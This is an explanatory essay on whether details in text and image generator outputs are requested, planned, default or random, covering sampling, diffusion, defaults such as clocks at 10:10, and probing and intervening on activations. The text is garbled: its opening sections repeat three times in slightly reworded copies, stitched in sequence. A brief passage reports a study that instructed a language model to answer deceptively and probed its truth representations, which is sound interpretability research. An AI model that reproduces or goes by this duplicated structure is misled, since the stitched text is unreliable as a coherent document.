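# Telling deliberate from incidental details in the output of generative models

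## What makes a detail deliberate, and how generators produce details

Generative models are computer programs that produce text or images from a written request, called a prompt. A ten-word prompt can yield a thousand-word story or a picture crowded with objects, so most details in the output go beyond the request. A detail is deliberate if the prompt asked for it, or if the model represented it in advance and that representation shaped the output that came before it. An incidental detail comes instead from a pattern learned in training or from a random number. Calling a detail deliberate in this sense implies nothing about consciousness.

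People often complain that the details in AI pictures have no logic behind them. Scott Alexander's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (2024), a blog post on how 11,000 people sorted fifty pictures into human and AI work, quotes an artist who goes by Ilzo and had tried an early version of the test. Alexander pressed her to explain why she disliked an AI picture by Piotr Binkowski of a ruined, ornamented gateway. "When real pictures have details, the details have logic to them," she answered. She pointed to a massive structure over a door in the left column ("Why? Who knows?") with nothing to match it on the right, where two and a half arches trail off instead. She added that human artists who don't know what a detail should be paint it vaguely, and the eye passes over it.

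Romero (2024), in *The Definitive Handbook For Spotting AI Art*, turned her remark into a rule that this logic is always present in human art and never in AI art. Alexander's results do not support so strong a rule. The median participant scored 60%, where guessing would give 50%, and professional artists scored 66%. The test included Ingres's painting *The Apotheosis of Homer*, whose temple bears the letters OMHP. The letters spell Homer's name in Greek, but they look like the gibberish that image generators used to produce, and 60% of participants took the painting for AI work. So a detail can look arbitrary when there is a good reason for it, and presumably it can also look sensible when there is none. Determining whether a request or a plan produced a detail therefore takes evidence about how the output came about, not just a judgment of whether the detail makes sense.

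### From a probability to a word

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, separates such a model into a probability distribution and a sampling function. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The function, Sample, takes that distribution and a random number r between 0 and 1, and returns one token:

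wᵢ = Sample( P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), rᵢ )

The program adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

In Simmons's example the prompt is "flip a coin", and the model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. A simple Sample function takes a random number r between 0 and 1 and returns "Heads" if r is below 0.51 and "Tails" otherwise. Nothing else in the process is random, so if an experimenter fixes the random numbers, in practice by fixing the seed from which the computer calculates them, the same prompt returns the same text.

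Sample can also be set to return the most probable token every time. The coin then lands heads in every run, even if the model gave heads a probability only two percentage points higher than tails. Because such a small difference can make a detail recur every time, it is worth checking the sampling settings before drawing conclusions from repetition.

Because each token depends on all the earlier ones, a token sampled early affects much of what follows. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, observe that a character's name is a single decision that propagates through a whole story. Chance may determine the name in the opening sentence, but its later appearances are not accidental, because the model is then continuing a text that already contains it.

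### From noise to a picture

Diffusion models, the main type of image generator considered here, start from random noise. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain, the method begins with a process that gradually corrupts real data into noise, and the model learns to run in the opposite direction. To make a new picture, the program draws a field of random numbers and passes it through the network many times. At each of these denoising steps the network predicts how much of the current state is noise, and the program updates the state accordingly. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) gives the step in a compact form, which with the prompt included becomes

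xₜ₋₁ = f( xₜ, ε(xₜ, t, e) )

where xₜ is the half-finished image at step t, ε is the predicted noise and e is a numerical encoding of the prompt. Coarse structure emerges first and fine detail later.

The prompt acts on every step. A text encoder turns it into a list of numbers for each token, and the denoising network draws on those lists through cross-attention, a mechanism that relates each part of the emerging image to each token of the text. Modern systems commonly do this work on a compressed version of the image and decode it into pixels at the end, according to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026). Many also strengthen the prompt's hold by a trick with the name classifier-free guidance. The program predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference by a factor ω:

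ε̃ = ε(prompt) + ω · [ ε(prompt) − ε(empty) ]

At that step, whatever the two predictions have in common comes from training and from the state of the image so far, not from the prompt.

Image generation starts from random noise. Under a deterministic method such as DDIM, the prompt and this starting noise together determine the image, while the older DDPM method adds more randomness during generation. Chance is harder to trace in an image than in a story because the starting noise affects the whole image at once, so no single random number accounts for a crooked arch. A language model uses a separate random number for each token, so one can identify the draw that made a coin in the story land heads.

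### Four origins

Details in an output are deliberate if they were requested or planned, and incidental if they are default or random. Incidental details can fairly be called "filler".

| Origin | Definition | In a story | In a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The prompt states or requires it | The lighthouse, after "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper" | The apple, after "An apple in a basket" |
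| Planned | The model represents it before producing it, and the representation shapes what leads up to it | The rhyme word at the end of a couplet | The corner in which the apple will lie |
| Default | The model nearly always supplies it when the prompt is silent | A name or setting from a small stock, after "Write a story" | Clock hands at 10:10 |
| Random | The sampling of words or the starting noise fixes it | Whether a tossed coin lands heads | The exact weave of the basket |

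A lighthouse can belong in the first row or the third, depending on how it got into the story, and the word alone doesn't show which. A detail can also have more than one origin, as when a model has a default stock of words and chance determines which of them appear in a given story. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four language models, using five bare prompts such as "Tell me a story". The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of them, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. None of these names is close to certain in a given run, but 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of just eleven words, including "lighthouse" (51.2%) and "keeper" (48.1%).

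### Why the default is the hard case

A default has most of the features people use to recognise a choice. It recurs, persists when the prompt is reworded, and has a cause that can be investigated, but it serves no purpose in the particular output.

Watch advertisements have shown 10:10 for decades, and experiments link that setting to a warmer emotional response to the product, so advertisers had a reason to use it. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, prompted 52 image models for pictures of three clocks without naming a time. In 67% of the 276 images, all three clocks showed 10:10. The models presumably learned this from advertising photographs, though the experiment measures how often the setting appears and cannot establish its source. If they did, they are reproducing the setting without the advertisers' reason for it, since the pictures aren't advertisements.

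Such a default can even override a request. When Cazzaniga wrote the requested times in digits (2:35, 6:50 and 11:20), 20 current models got all three clocks right in only 34% of images, and 21% of images still had every clock at 10:10. Three of those models put every dial at 10:10 whether the prompt gave no time, gave the digits or described the position of the hands. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports that 10:10 accounted for 48.0% of the readable clocks from the model Flux.2, even under varied requests. A clock at 10:10 is therefore poor evidence that a model followed the prompt, even when the prompt asks for 10:10. A better test is to ask for another time and see whether the hands move. The default also varies between models, so an investigator has to establish it for each one. On a second platform, with no time in the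 prompt, Nano Banana Pro set 54 of 54 dials to 10:10 and Ideogram 4.5 only 2 of 54.

The source of the story defaults is less obvious. The name Elias is about 900 times as frequent in Hamilton and Mimno's generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, so the models are not simply imitating published fiction. Hamilton and Mimno also examined the training data of OLMo 3, one of the four models, because that data is public. The eleven words were rare in its web text. They were more common in the stories used for post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the examples for direct imitation to 10.9% in those for reinforcement learning. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this work as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents.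 That seems to me too strong a reading of a word count, because Hamilton and Mimno report no retraining without those stories and leave open why so small a share would have so large an effect.

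## What makes a detail deliberate, and how generators produce details

Generative models are computer programs that produce text or images from a written request, called a prompt. A ten-word prompt can yield a thousand-word story or a picture crowded with objects, so the prompt doesn't specify most details in the output. A detail is deliberate if it has an identifiable reason inside the process that produced it: either the prompt specified it, or the model represented it in advance and that representation shaped what led up to it. An incidental detail also has a cause, but the cause is a pattern learned in training or a random number. Calling a detail deliberate does not imply that the model is conscious.

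People often complain that the details in AI pictures have no logic behind them. Scott Alexander's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (2024), a blog post on how 11,000 people sorted fifty pictures into human and AI work, quotes an artist who goes by Ilzo on this point. She had tried an early version of the test, and Alexander pressed her to explain why she disliked an AI picture by Piotr Binkowski of a ruined, ornamented gateway. "When real pictures have details, the details have logic to them," she answered. She pointed to a massive structure over a door in the left column ("Why? Who knows?") with nothing to match it on the right, where two and a half arches trail off instead. She added that human artists who don't know what a detail should be paint it vaguely, and the eye passes over it.

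Romero (2024), in *The Definitive Handbook For Spotting AI Art*, turned her remark into the rule that this logic is always present in human art and never in AI art. Alexander's results do not support anything so strong. The median participant scored 60%, where guessing would give 50%, and professional artists scored 66%. One of the pictures was Ingres's painting *The Apotheosis of Homer*, whose temple bears the letters OMHP. They spell Homer's name in Greek but look like gibberish to an English reader, and 60% of participants took the painting for AI work. So a detail can look arbitrary and have a good reason, and presumably a detail can also look sensible and have none. Whether a detail makes sense to a viewer is therefore a separate question from whether a request or a plan produced it, and answering the second question takes evidence about how the output came about.

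### From a probability to a word

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, separates such a model into a probability distribution and a sampling function. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The function, Sample, takes that distribution and a random number r between 0 and 1, and returns one token:

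wᵢ = Sample( P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), rᵢ )

The program adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

In Simmons's example, the prompt is "flip a coin", and the model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. A simple Sample function takes a random number r between 0 and 1 and returns "Heads" if r is below 0.51 and "Tails" otherwise. Nothing else in the process is random, so the same prompt returns the same text if an experimenter fixes the random numbers, in practice by fixing the seed from which the computer calculates them.

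Sample can also be set to return the most probable token every time. The coin then lands heads in every run, although the model gave the two outcomes almost equal probabilities. Since a margin of two percentage points can be enough to make a detail recur in every run, it makes sense to check the sampling settings before drawing conclusions from repetition.

Because each token depends on all the earlier ones, a token sampled near the start influences the rest of the text. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, observe that a character's name is a single decision that propagates through a whole story. The model may pick the name by chance in the opening sentence, but later appearances are not accidental, because the name is already in the text the model is continuing.

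### From noise to a picture

Diffusion models, a central class of image generators, start from random noise. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain, the method begins with a process that gradually corrupts real data into noise, and the model learns to run in the opposite direction. To make a new picture, the program draws a field of random numbers and passes it through the network many times. At each of these denoising steps the network predicts the noise in the current state, and the program updates the state accordingly. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) gives the step in a compact form, which with the prompt included becomes

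xₜ₋₁ = f( xₜ, ε(xₜ, t, e) )

where xₜ is the half-finished image at step t, ε is the predicted noise and e is a numerical encoding of the prompt. Coarse structure emerges first and fine detail later.

The prompt acts on every step. A text encoder turns it into a list of numbers for each token, and the denoising network draws on those lists through cross-attention, a mechanism that relates each part of the emerging image to each token of the text. Modern systems commonly do this work on a compressed version of the image and decode it into pixels at the end, according to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026). A further technique, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the prompt's hold. The program predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference by a factor ω:

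ε̃ = ε(prompt) + ω · [ ε(prompt) − ε(empty) ]

What the two predictions have in common comes from training and from the image so far, not from the prompt's influence at that step.

A diffusion model starts from random noise. Under a deterministic method such as DDIM, that noise and the prompt together determine the picture, while the older DDPM method also adds randomness during generation. The effects of chance are harder to trace in a picture than in a story. A language model uses a separate random number for each token, so one can identify the draw that made a coin in a story land heads. The starting noise of an image affects the whole image at once, so a crooked arch can't be traced to a single number.

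### Four origins

A detail can enter an output in four ways. Requested and planned details are deliberate, while default and random details are incidental and can fairly be called "filler".

| Origin | Definition | In a story | In a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The prompt states or requires it | The lighthouse, after "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper" | The apple, after "An apple in a basket" |
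| Planned | The model represents it before producing it, and the representation shapes what leads up to it | The rhyme word at the end of a couplet | The corner in which the apple will lie |
| Default | The model nearly always supplies it when the prompt is silent | A name or setting from a small stock, after "Write a story" | Clock hands at 10:10 |
| Random | The sampling of words or the starting noise fixes it | Whether a tossed coin lands heads | The exact weave of the basket |

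A lighthouse can belong in the first row or the third, depending on how it got into the story, and the word alone doesn't show which. A detail can also have more than one origin. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four language models, using five bare prompts such as "Tell me a story". The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%, so none of these names is close to certain in a given run. Yet 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of just eleven words, including "lighthouse" (51.2%) and "keeper" (48.1%). The models draw on a default stock of details, and which ones appear in a given story is a matter of chance.

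### Why the default is the hard case

A default has most of the features by which people recognise a choice. It recurs, persists when the prompt is reworded, and has a cause that one can look for, but it serves no purpose in the particular output.

Watch advertisements have shown the time as 10:10 for decades, and advertisers had a reason to choose it, since experiments link that position of the hands to a more positive emotional response to the product. For *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image models for pictures of three clocks without naming a time. In 67% of the 276 images, all three clocks showed 10:10. The experiment cannot establish where the models got this habit, but they presumably picked it up from advertising photographs. If so, they reproduce the time even in pictures that aren't advertising anything, where the advertisers' reason no longer applies.

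Such a default can even override a request. When Cazzaniga wrote the wanted times in digits (2:35, 6:50 and 11:20), 20 current models got all three clocks right in only 34% of images, and 21% of images still had every clock at 10:10. Three of those models put every dial at 10:10 whether the prompt gave no time, gave the digits or described the position of the hands. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports the same tendency under varied requests, with 10:10 accounting for 48.0% of the readable clocks from the model Flux.2. Even when the prompt asks for 10:10, a clock showing that time is therefore poor evidence that the model followed the prompt, and one would have to request another time and see whether the hands move. The default also differs between models, so an investigator has to establish it separately for each one. On a second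 platform, with no time in the prompt, Nano Banana Pro set 54 of 54 dials to 10:10 and Ideogram 4.5 set only 2 of 54.

The source of the story defaults is less obvious. Elias is about 900 times as frequent in Hamilton and Mimno's generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, so the models are not simply imitating published fiction. One of the four models comes from the OLMo 3 family, whose training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno searched that data for the eleven words. The words were rare in the web text. They were more common in the stories from post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the examples for direct imitation to 10.9% in those for reinforcement learning. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this work as an end-to-end attribution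 of the pattern to its source documents. That is a strong claim to base on word counts, since Hamilton and Mimno report no retraining without those stories and leave open why so small a share would have so large an effect.

### Three questions to ask of a detail

To judge whether a detail is deliberate, we can check whether it recurs when the generator runs again with the same prompt and a new seed. We can also check whether the model represented the detail before producing it, and whether removing that representation removes both the detail and anything earlier in the output that set it up.

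Rerunning a prompt separates random details from defaults and requests, which recur, and changing the prompt then separates requests from defaults. Reruns are less useful for identifying plans, because an early random draw can settle which plan the model follows, and a new seed may lead to a different one. A planned detail must be represented in the model before it appears, but a default might be too. The name Elias, for example, could be represented a sentence early. Identifying a plan therefore depends mostly on erasing the representation and seeing what else changes. Suppose a story ends with a key under a flowerpot, and its opening paragraph mentions the flowerpot. If an experimenter finds the key represented during the opening, erases it, and gets a story with neither key nor flowerpot, then the flowerpot was there for the sake of the key. If the experimenter instead erased "Elias" from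 a default story set in a lighthouse, one would expect the same setting with another name.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found a similar pattern in the output of 20 models, across 44,782 stories. Lists of banned names suppressed the favourites, but new names took their place and became repetitive in turn, as if the repetition were tied to the slot more than to any one name. Switching on a model's reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate thoughts before answering, did not change the pattern of names.

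### Reading activations and changing them

Questions about representation require access to the inside of the model. While a network processes an input it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, at every layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the methods for interpreting them. A feature is, in the usual simplification, a direction in the space of activations that tends to stand for one concept, such as the colour blue. The activations h are then roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

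h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each weight α measures how strongly a concept is present. A single neuron rarely corresponds to a single concept, so researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a few directions chosen from a large set. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to straight directions as a useful approximation that fails in some cases.

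A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. An experimenter collects activations from stories with and without a lighthouse, say, and trains the probe to tell them apart. An intervention changes the activations while the model is generating. To remove what a probe has found along its direction w, one subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

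For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (0, 2), then h·w = 8 and ‖w‖² = 4, so the formula subtracts 2 × (0, 2) from h and leaves (3, 0). The model then continues from the altered activations. An experimenter can also add a feature, or copy activations from one run into another.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues give several reasons. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property, the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may be so flexible that it fits noise. One safeguard against the last problem is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

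Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what can be decoded from a model's activations and what causes its output. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and used a probe that predicts from its activations whether a statement is true. They then ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing a matched set that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered with a valid "True" or "False" every time, so general damage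 does not explain the flips. On fresh data, features high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, those high only for the probe flipped 8.5%, and random features flipped 1.0%, so the probe-only features clearly had some effect too. Still, the probe alone could not have identified which features were effective.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in vision networks that count objects: activations in the middle layers affected the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from activations that had no influence on the answer. A probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that a standard regression probe can predict a quantity well even when intervening along the probe's direction has the wrong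 effect. It proposes choosing the probe's settings by how well interventions work.

The results of interventions can also be misleading. If removing information from a model does not change its output, the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer by another route. A changed output may mean that the experimenter erased more than intended.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the image model Stable Diffusion v1.4, run for 50 denoising steps. They could predict where objects would end up from activations in the first step, when the model's own estimate of the final image contained no visual clues. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", they strengthened the apple feature in the bottom-right quadrant and suppressed it everywhere else, and the apples appeared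 in the bottom right. Similar interventions midway through the process changed style but not layout, and late ones changed only minor texture.

The position has an early representation, and changing that representation changes the picture. I would still count the corner as planned only in a thin sense. The prompt gives no position, and the starting noise may well have selected the corner, in which case the position came from chance and the representation put it into effect. The experiment also does not show that the model was already shaping other parts of the picture to fit the apple.

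## What makes a detail deliberate, and how generators produce details

Generative models are computer programs that produce text or images from a written request, the prompt. A ten-word prompt can produce a thousand-word story or a picture crowded with objects, so most details in the output go beyond the request. A detail is deliberate if there is an identifiable reason for it inside the process that produced it, meaning that either the prompt asked for it or the model represented it in advance and that representation shaped what led up to it. An incidental detail also has a cause, but the cause is a pattern learned in training or a random number. This definition does not depend on whether the model is conscious.

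A common complaint about AI pictures is that their details have no logic behind them. Scott Alexander's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (2024), a blog post on how 11,000 people sorted fifty pictures into human and AI work, quotes an artist who goes by Ilzo and had tried an early version of the test. She disliked an AI picture by Piotr Binkowski of a ruined, ornamented gateway. "When real pictures have details, the details have logic to them," she told Alexander. In the gateway she found a massive structure over a door in the left column ("Why? Who knows?") and nothing to match it on the right, where two and a half arches trail off instead. She added that human artists who don't know what a detail should be paint it vaguely, and the eye passes over it.

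Romero (2024), in *The Definitive Handbook For Spotting AI Art*, turned her remark into a rule that this logic is always present in human art and never in AI art. Alexander's results do not support so strong a rule. The median participant scored 60%, where guessing would give 50%, and professional artists scored 66%. For example, 60% of participants took Ingres's painting *The Apotheosis of Homer* for AI work. Its temple bears the letters OMHP, which look like gibberish to an English reader but spell Homer's name in Greek. A detail that looks arbitrary can therefore have a good reason behind it, and presumably one that looks sensible can have none. To tell whether a request or a plan produced a detail, we need evidence about how the output was made, beyond whether the detail makes sense to a viewer.

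### From a probability to a word

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, separates such a model into a probability distribution and a sampling function. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The function, Sample, takes that distribution and a random number r between 0 and 1, and returns one token:

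wᵢ = Sample( P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), rᵢ )

The program adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

In Simmons's example, the prompt is "flip a coin", and the model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. A simple Sample function takes a random number r between 0 and 1 and returns "Heads" if r is below 0.51 and "Tails" otherwise. Nothing else in the process is random, so if an experimenter fixes the random numbers, the same prompt returns the same text. In practice, this means fixing the seed from which the computer calculates them.

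Sample can also be set to return the most probable token every time. The coin then lands heads in every run, even though the model gave heads a probability only two percentage points higher than tails. A detail can therefore recur in every run when an alternative was almost as probable, which is a good reason to check the sampling settings before drawing conclusions from repetition.

Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a token sampled near the start affects much of what follows. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, observe that a character's name is a single decision that propagates through a whole story. The model may pick the name by chance in the opening sentence, but later appearances are not accidental, because the name is by then part of the text the model is continuing.

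### From noise to a picture

Diffusion models, a central class of image generators, start from random noise. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain, the method begins with a process that gradually corrupts real data into noise, and the model learns to run in the opposite direction. To make a new picture, the program draws a field of random numbers and passes it through the network many times. At each of these denoising steps the network predicts the noise in the current state, and the program updates the state accordingly. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) gives the step in a compact form, which with the prompt included becomes

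xₜ₋₁ = f( xₜ, ε(xₜ, t, e) )

where xₜ is the half-finished image at step t, ε is the predicted noise and e is a numerical encoding of the prompt. Coarse structure emerges first and fine detail later.

The prompt acts on every step. A text encoder turns it into a list of numbers for each token, and the denoising network draws on those lists through cross-attention, a mechanism that relates each part of the emerging image to each token of the text. Modern systems commonly do this work on a compressed version of the image and decode it into pixels at the end, according to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026). A further technique, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the prompt's hold. The program predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference by a factor ω:

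ε̃ = ε(prompt) + ω · [ ε(prompt) − ε(empty) ]

Whatever the two predictions have in common comes from training and from the state of the image so far, not from the prompt at that step.

A diffusion model starts an image from random noise. Under a deterministic method such as DDIM, that noise and the prompt together determine the picture, while the older DDPM method adds more randomness during generation. Chance is harder to trace in a picture than in a story. A language model uses a separate random number for each token, so a detail such as a coin landing heads can be traced to a particular draw. The starting noise of an image affects the whole picture, so a crooked arch can't be traced to any single number.

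### Four origins

A detail in an output can be requested, planned, default or random. Requested and planned details are deliberate, while the other two kinds are incidental and can fairly be called "filler".

| Origin | Definition | In a story | In a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The prompt states or requires it | The lighthouse, after "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper" | The apple, after "An apple in a basket" |
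| Planned | The model represents it before producing it, and the representation shapes what leads up to it | The rhyme word at the end of a couplet | The corner in which the apple will lie |
| Default | The model nearly always supplies it when the prompt is silent | A name or setting from a small stock, after "Write a story" | Clock hands at 10:10 |
| Random | The sampling of words or the starting noise fixes it | Whether a tossed coin lands heads | The exact weave of the basket |

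A lighthouse can appear in one story because the user requested it and in another because it is a model's default, and the word alone doesn't show which. A detail can also result from both default and chance, when a model favors a small set of words and chance determines which of them appear in a given story. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four language models, using five bare prompts such as "Tell me a story". The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%, so none of these names is close to certain in a given run. Yet 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of just eleven words, including "lighthouse" (51.2%) and "keeper" (48.1%).

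### Why the default is the hard case

A default has most of the signs people use to recognise a choice. It recurs, persists when the prompt is reworded, and has a cause one can look for, but it serves no purpose in the particular output.

Watch advertisements have shown 10:10 for decades, and advertisers had a reason to choose it, since experiments link the pose to a more positive emotional response to the product. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image models for pictures of three clocks without naming a time, and all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the 276 images. The models presumably learned the pose from advertising photographs, though the experiment measured only how often it appears and cannot establish where it came from. If they did, they reproduce it even in pictures that aren't advertising anything, where the advertisers' reason doesn't apply.

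Such a default can even override a request. When Cazzaniga wrote the wanted times in digits (2:35, 6:50 and 11:20), 20 current models got all three clocks right in only 34% of images, and 21% of images still had every clock at 10:10. Three of those models put every dial at 10:10 whether the prompt gave no time, gave the digits or described the position of the hands. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports that 10:10 accounted for 48.0% of the readable clocks that the model Flux.2 produced across varied requests. A clock at 10:10 is therefore poor evidence that the model followed the prompt, even when the prompt asks for 10:10. Testing this requires asking for another time and seeing whether the hands move. Not all models share this default. On a second platform, with no time in the prompt, Nano Banana Pro set 54 of 54 dials to 10:10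 and Ideogram 4.5 only 2 of 54, so an investigator has to establish the default separately for each model.

The story defaults have a less obvious source. Elias is about 900 times as frequent in Hamilton and Mimno's generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, so the models are not simply imitating published fiction. Hamilton and Mimno also examined the training data of one of the four models, which belongs to the OLMo family and has public training data. The eleven words were rare in its web text. They were more common in the stories from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but even there only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the examples for direct imitation to 10.9% in those for reinforcement learning. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this work as an end-to-end attribution of the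 pattern to its source documents, which is a strong claim to base on word counts. Hamilton and Mimno do not report retraining the model without those stories, and they leave open why so small a share would have so large an effect.

### Three questions to ask of a detail

To judge whether a detail is deliberate, we can check whether it recurs when the generator runs again with the same prompt and a new seed. We can also check whether the model represented the detail before producing it, and whether removing that representation removes both the detail and whatever set it up.

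Rerunning a prompt separates random details from defaults and requested details, and changing the prompt then separates requested details from defaults. Reruns are less useful for identifying plans, because an early random draw can settle which plan the model follows, and a new seed may lead to a different one. A planned detail must be represented inside the model before it appears, but a default might be too. For example, the model could represent the name Elias a sentence before writing it. The main test for a plan is therefore to remove the representation and see what else changes. Suppose a story ends with a key under a flowerpot, and its opening paragraph mentions the flowerpot. If an experimenter finds the key represented during the opening, erases that representation, and gets a story with neither key nor flowerpot, then the model included the flowerpot because of the key. Erasing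 "Elias" from a default story set in a lighthouse would probably change the name and leave the setting the same.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found something similar by looking only at outputs, across 20 models and 44,782 stories. Lists of banned names suppressed the names the models used most, but new names replaced them and became repetitive in turn. The repetition may be tied more to the place in the story where a name is needed than to any particular name. Switching on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through intermediate steps before answering, did not change the pattern of names.

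### Reading activations and changing them

Questions about representation require access to the inside of the model. While a network processes an input it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, at every layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the methods for interpreting them. A feature is, in the usual simplification, a direction in the space of activations that tends to stand for one concept, such as the colour blue. The activations h are then roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

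h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each weight α measures how strongly a concept is present. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to reconstruct the activations by combining a few directions from a large set. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to straight directions as a useful approximation that fails in some cases.

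A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. An experimenter collects activations from stories with and without a lighthouse, say, and trains the probe to tell them apart. An intervention changes the activations while the model is generating. To remove what a probe has found along its direction w, one subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

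For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (0, 2), then h·w is 8 and ‖w‖² is 4, so the formula subtracts 2 × (0, 2) from h and leaves (3, 0). The model then continues from the altered activations. An experimenter can also add a feature, or copy activations from one run into another.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues give several reasons: the probe may have detected something that merely accompanies the property, the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may be so flexible that it fits noise. One safeguard against excess flexibility is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

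Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can decode from a model and what affects the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively. They then ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways, by how closely each lined up with a probe that reads truth from the model's activations and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. The two top-16 lists shared only 2 features. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing a matched set that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still gave a valid "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of general damage. On held-out data,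 the difference was smaller: 12.2% for features high on both measures, 8.5% for those high only for the probe, and 1.0% for random features. The probe-only features therefore did affect answers, but alignment with the probe alone would not have identified the most effective features.

A probe's failure to find information is also weak evidence that the information is absent. In vision networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that affected the answer although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from object activations that had no influence on the answer. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) warns that an ordinary regression probe can predict a quantity well while pointing in a direction that the network does not use. It proposes tuning the probe according to how well interventions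 along its direction work.

Interventions that remove information from a model can also mislead. The output may stay the same because the model holds that information elsewhere or reaches the answer by another route, and it may change because the experimenter erased more than intended.

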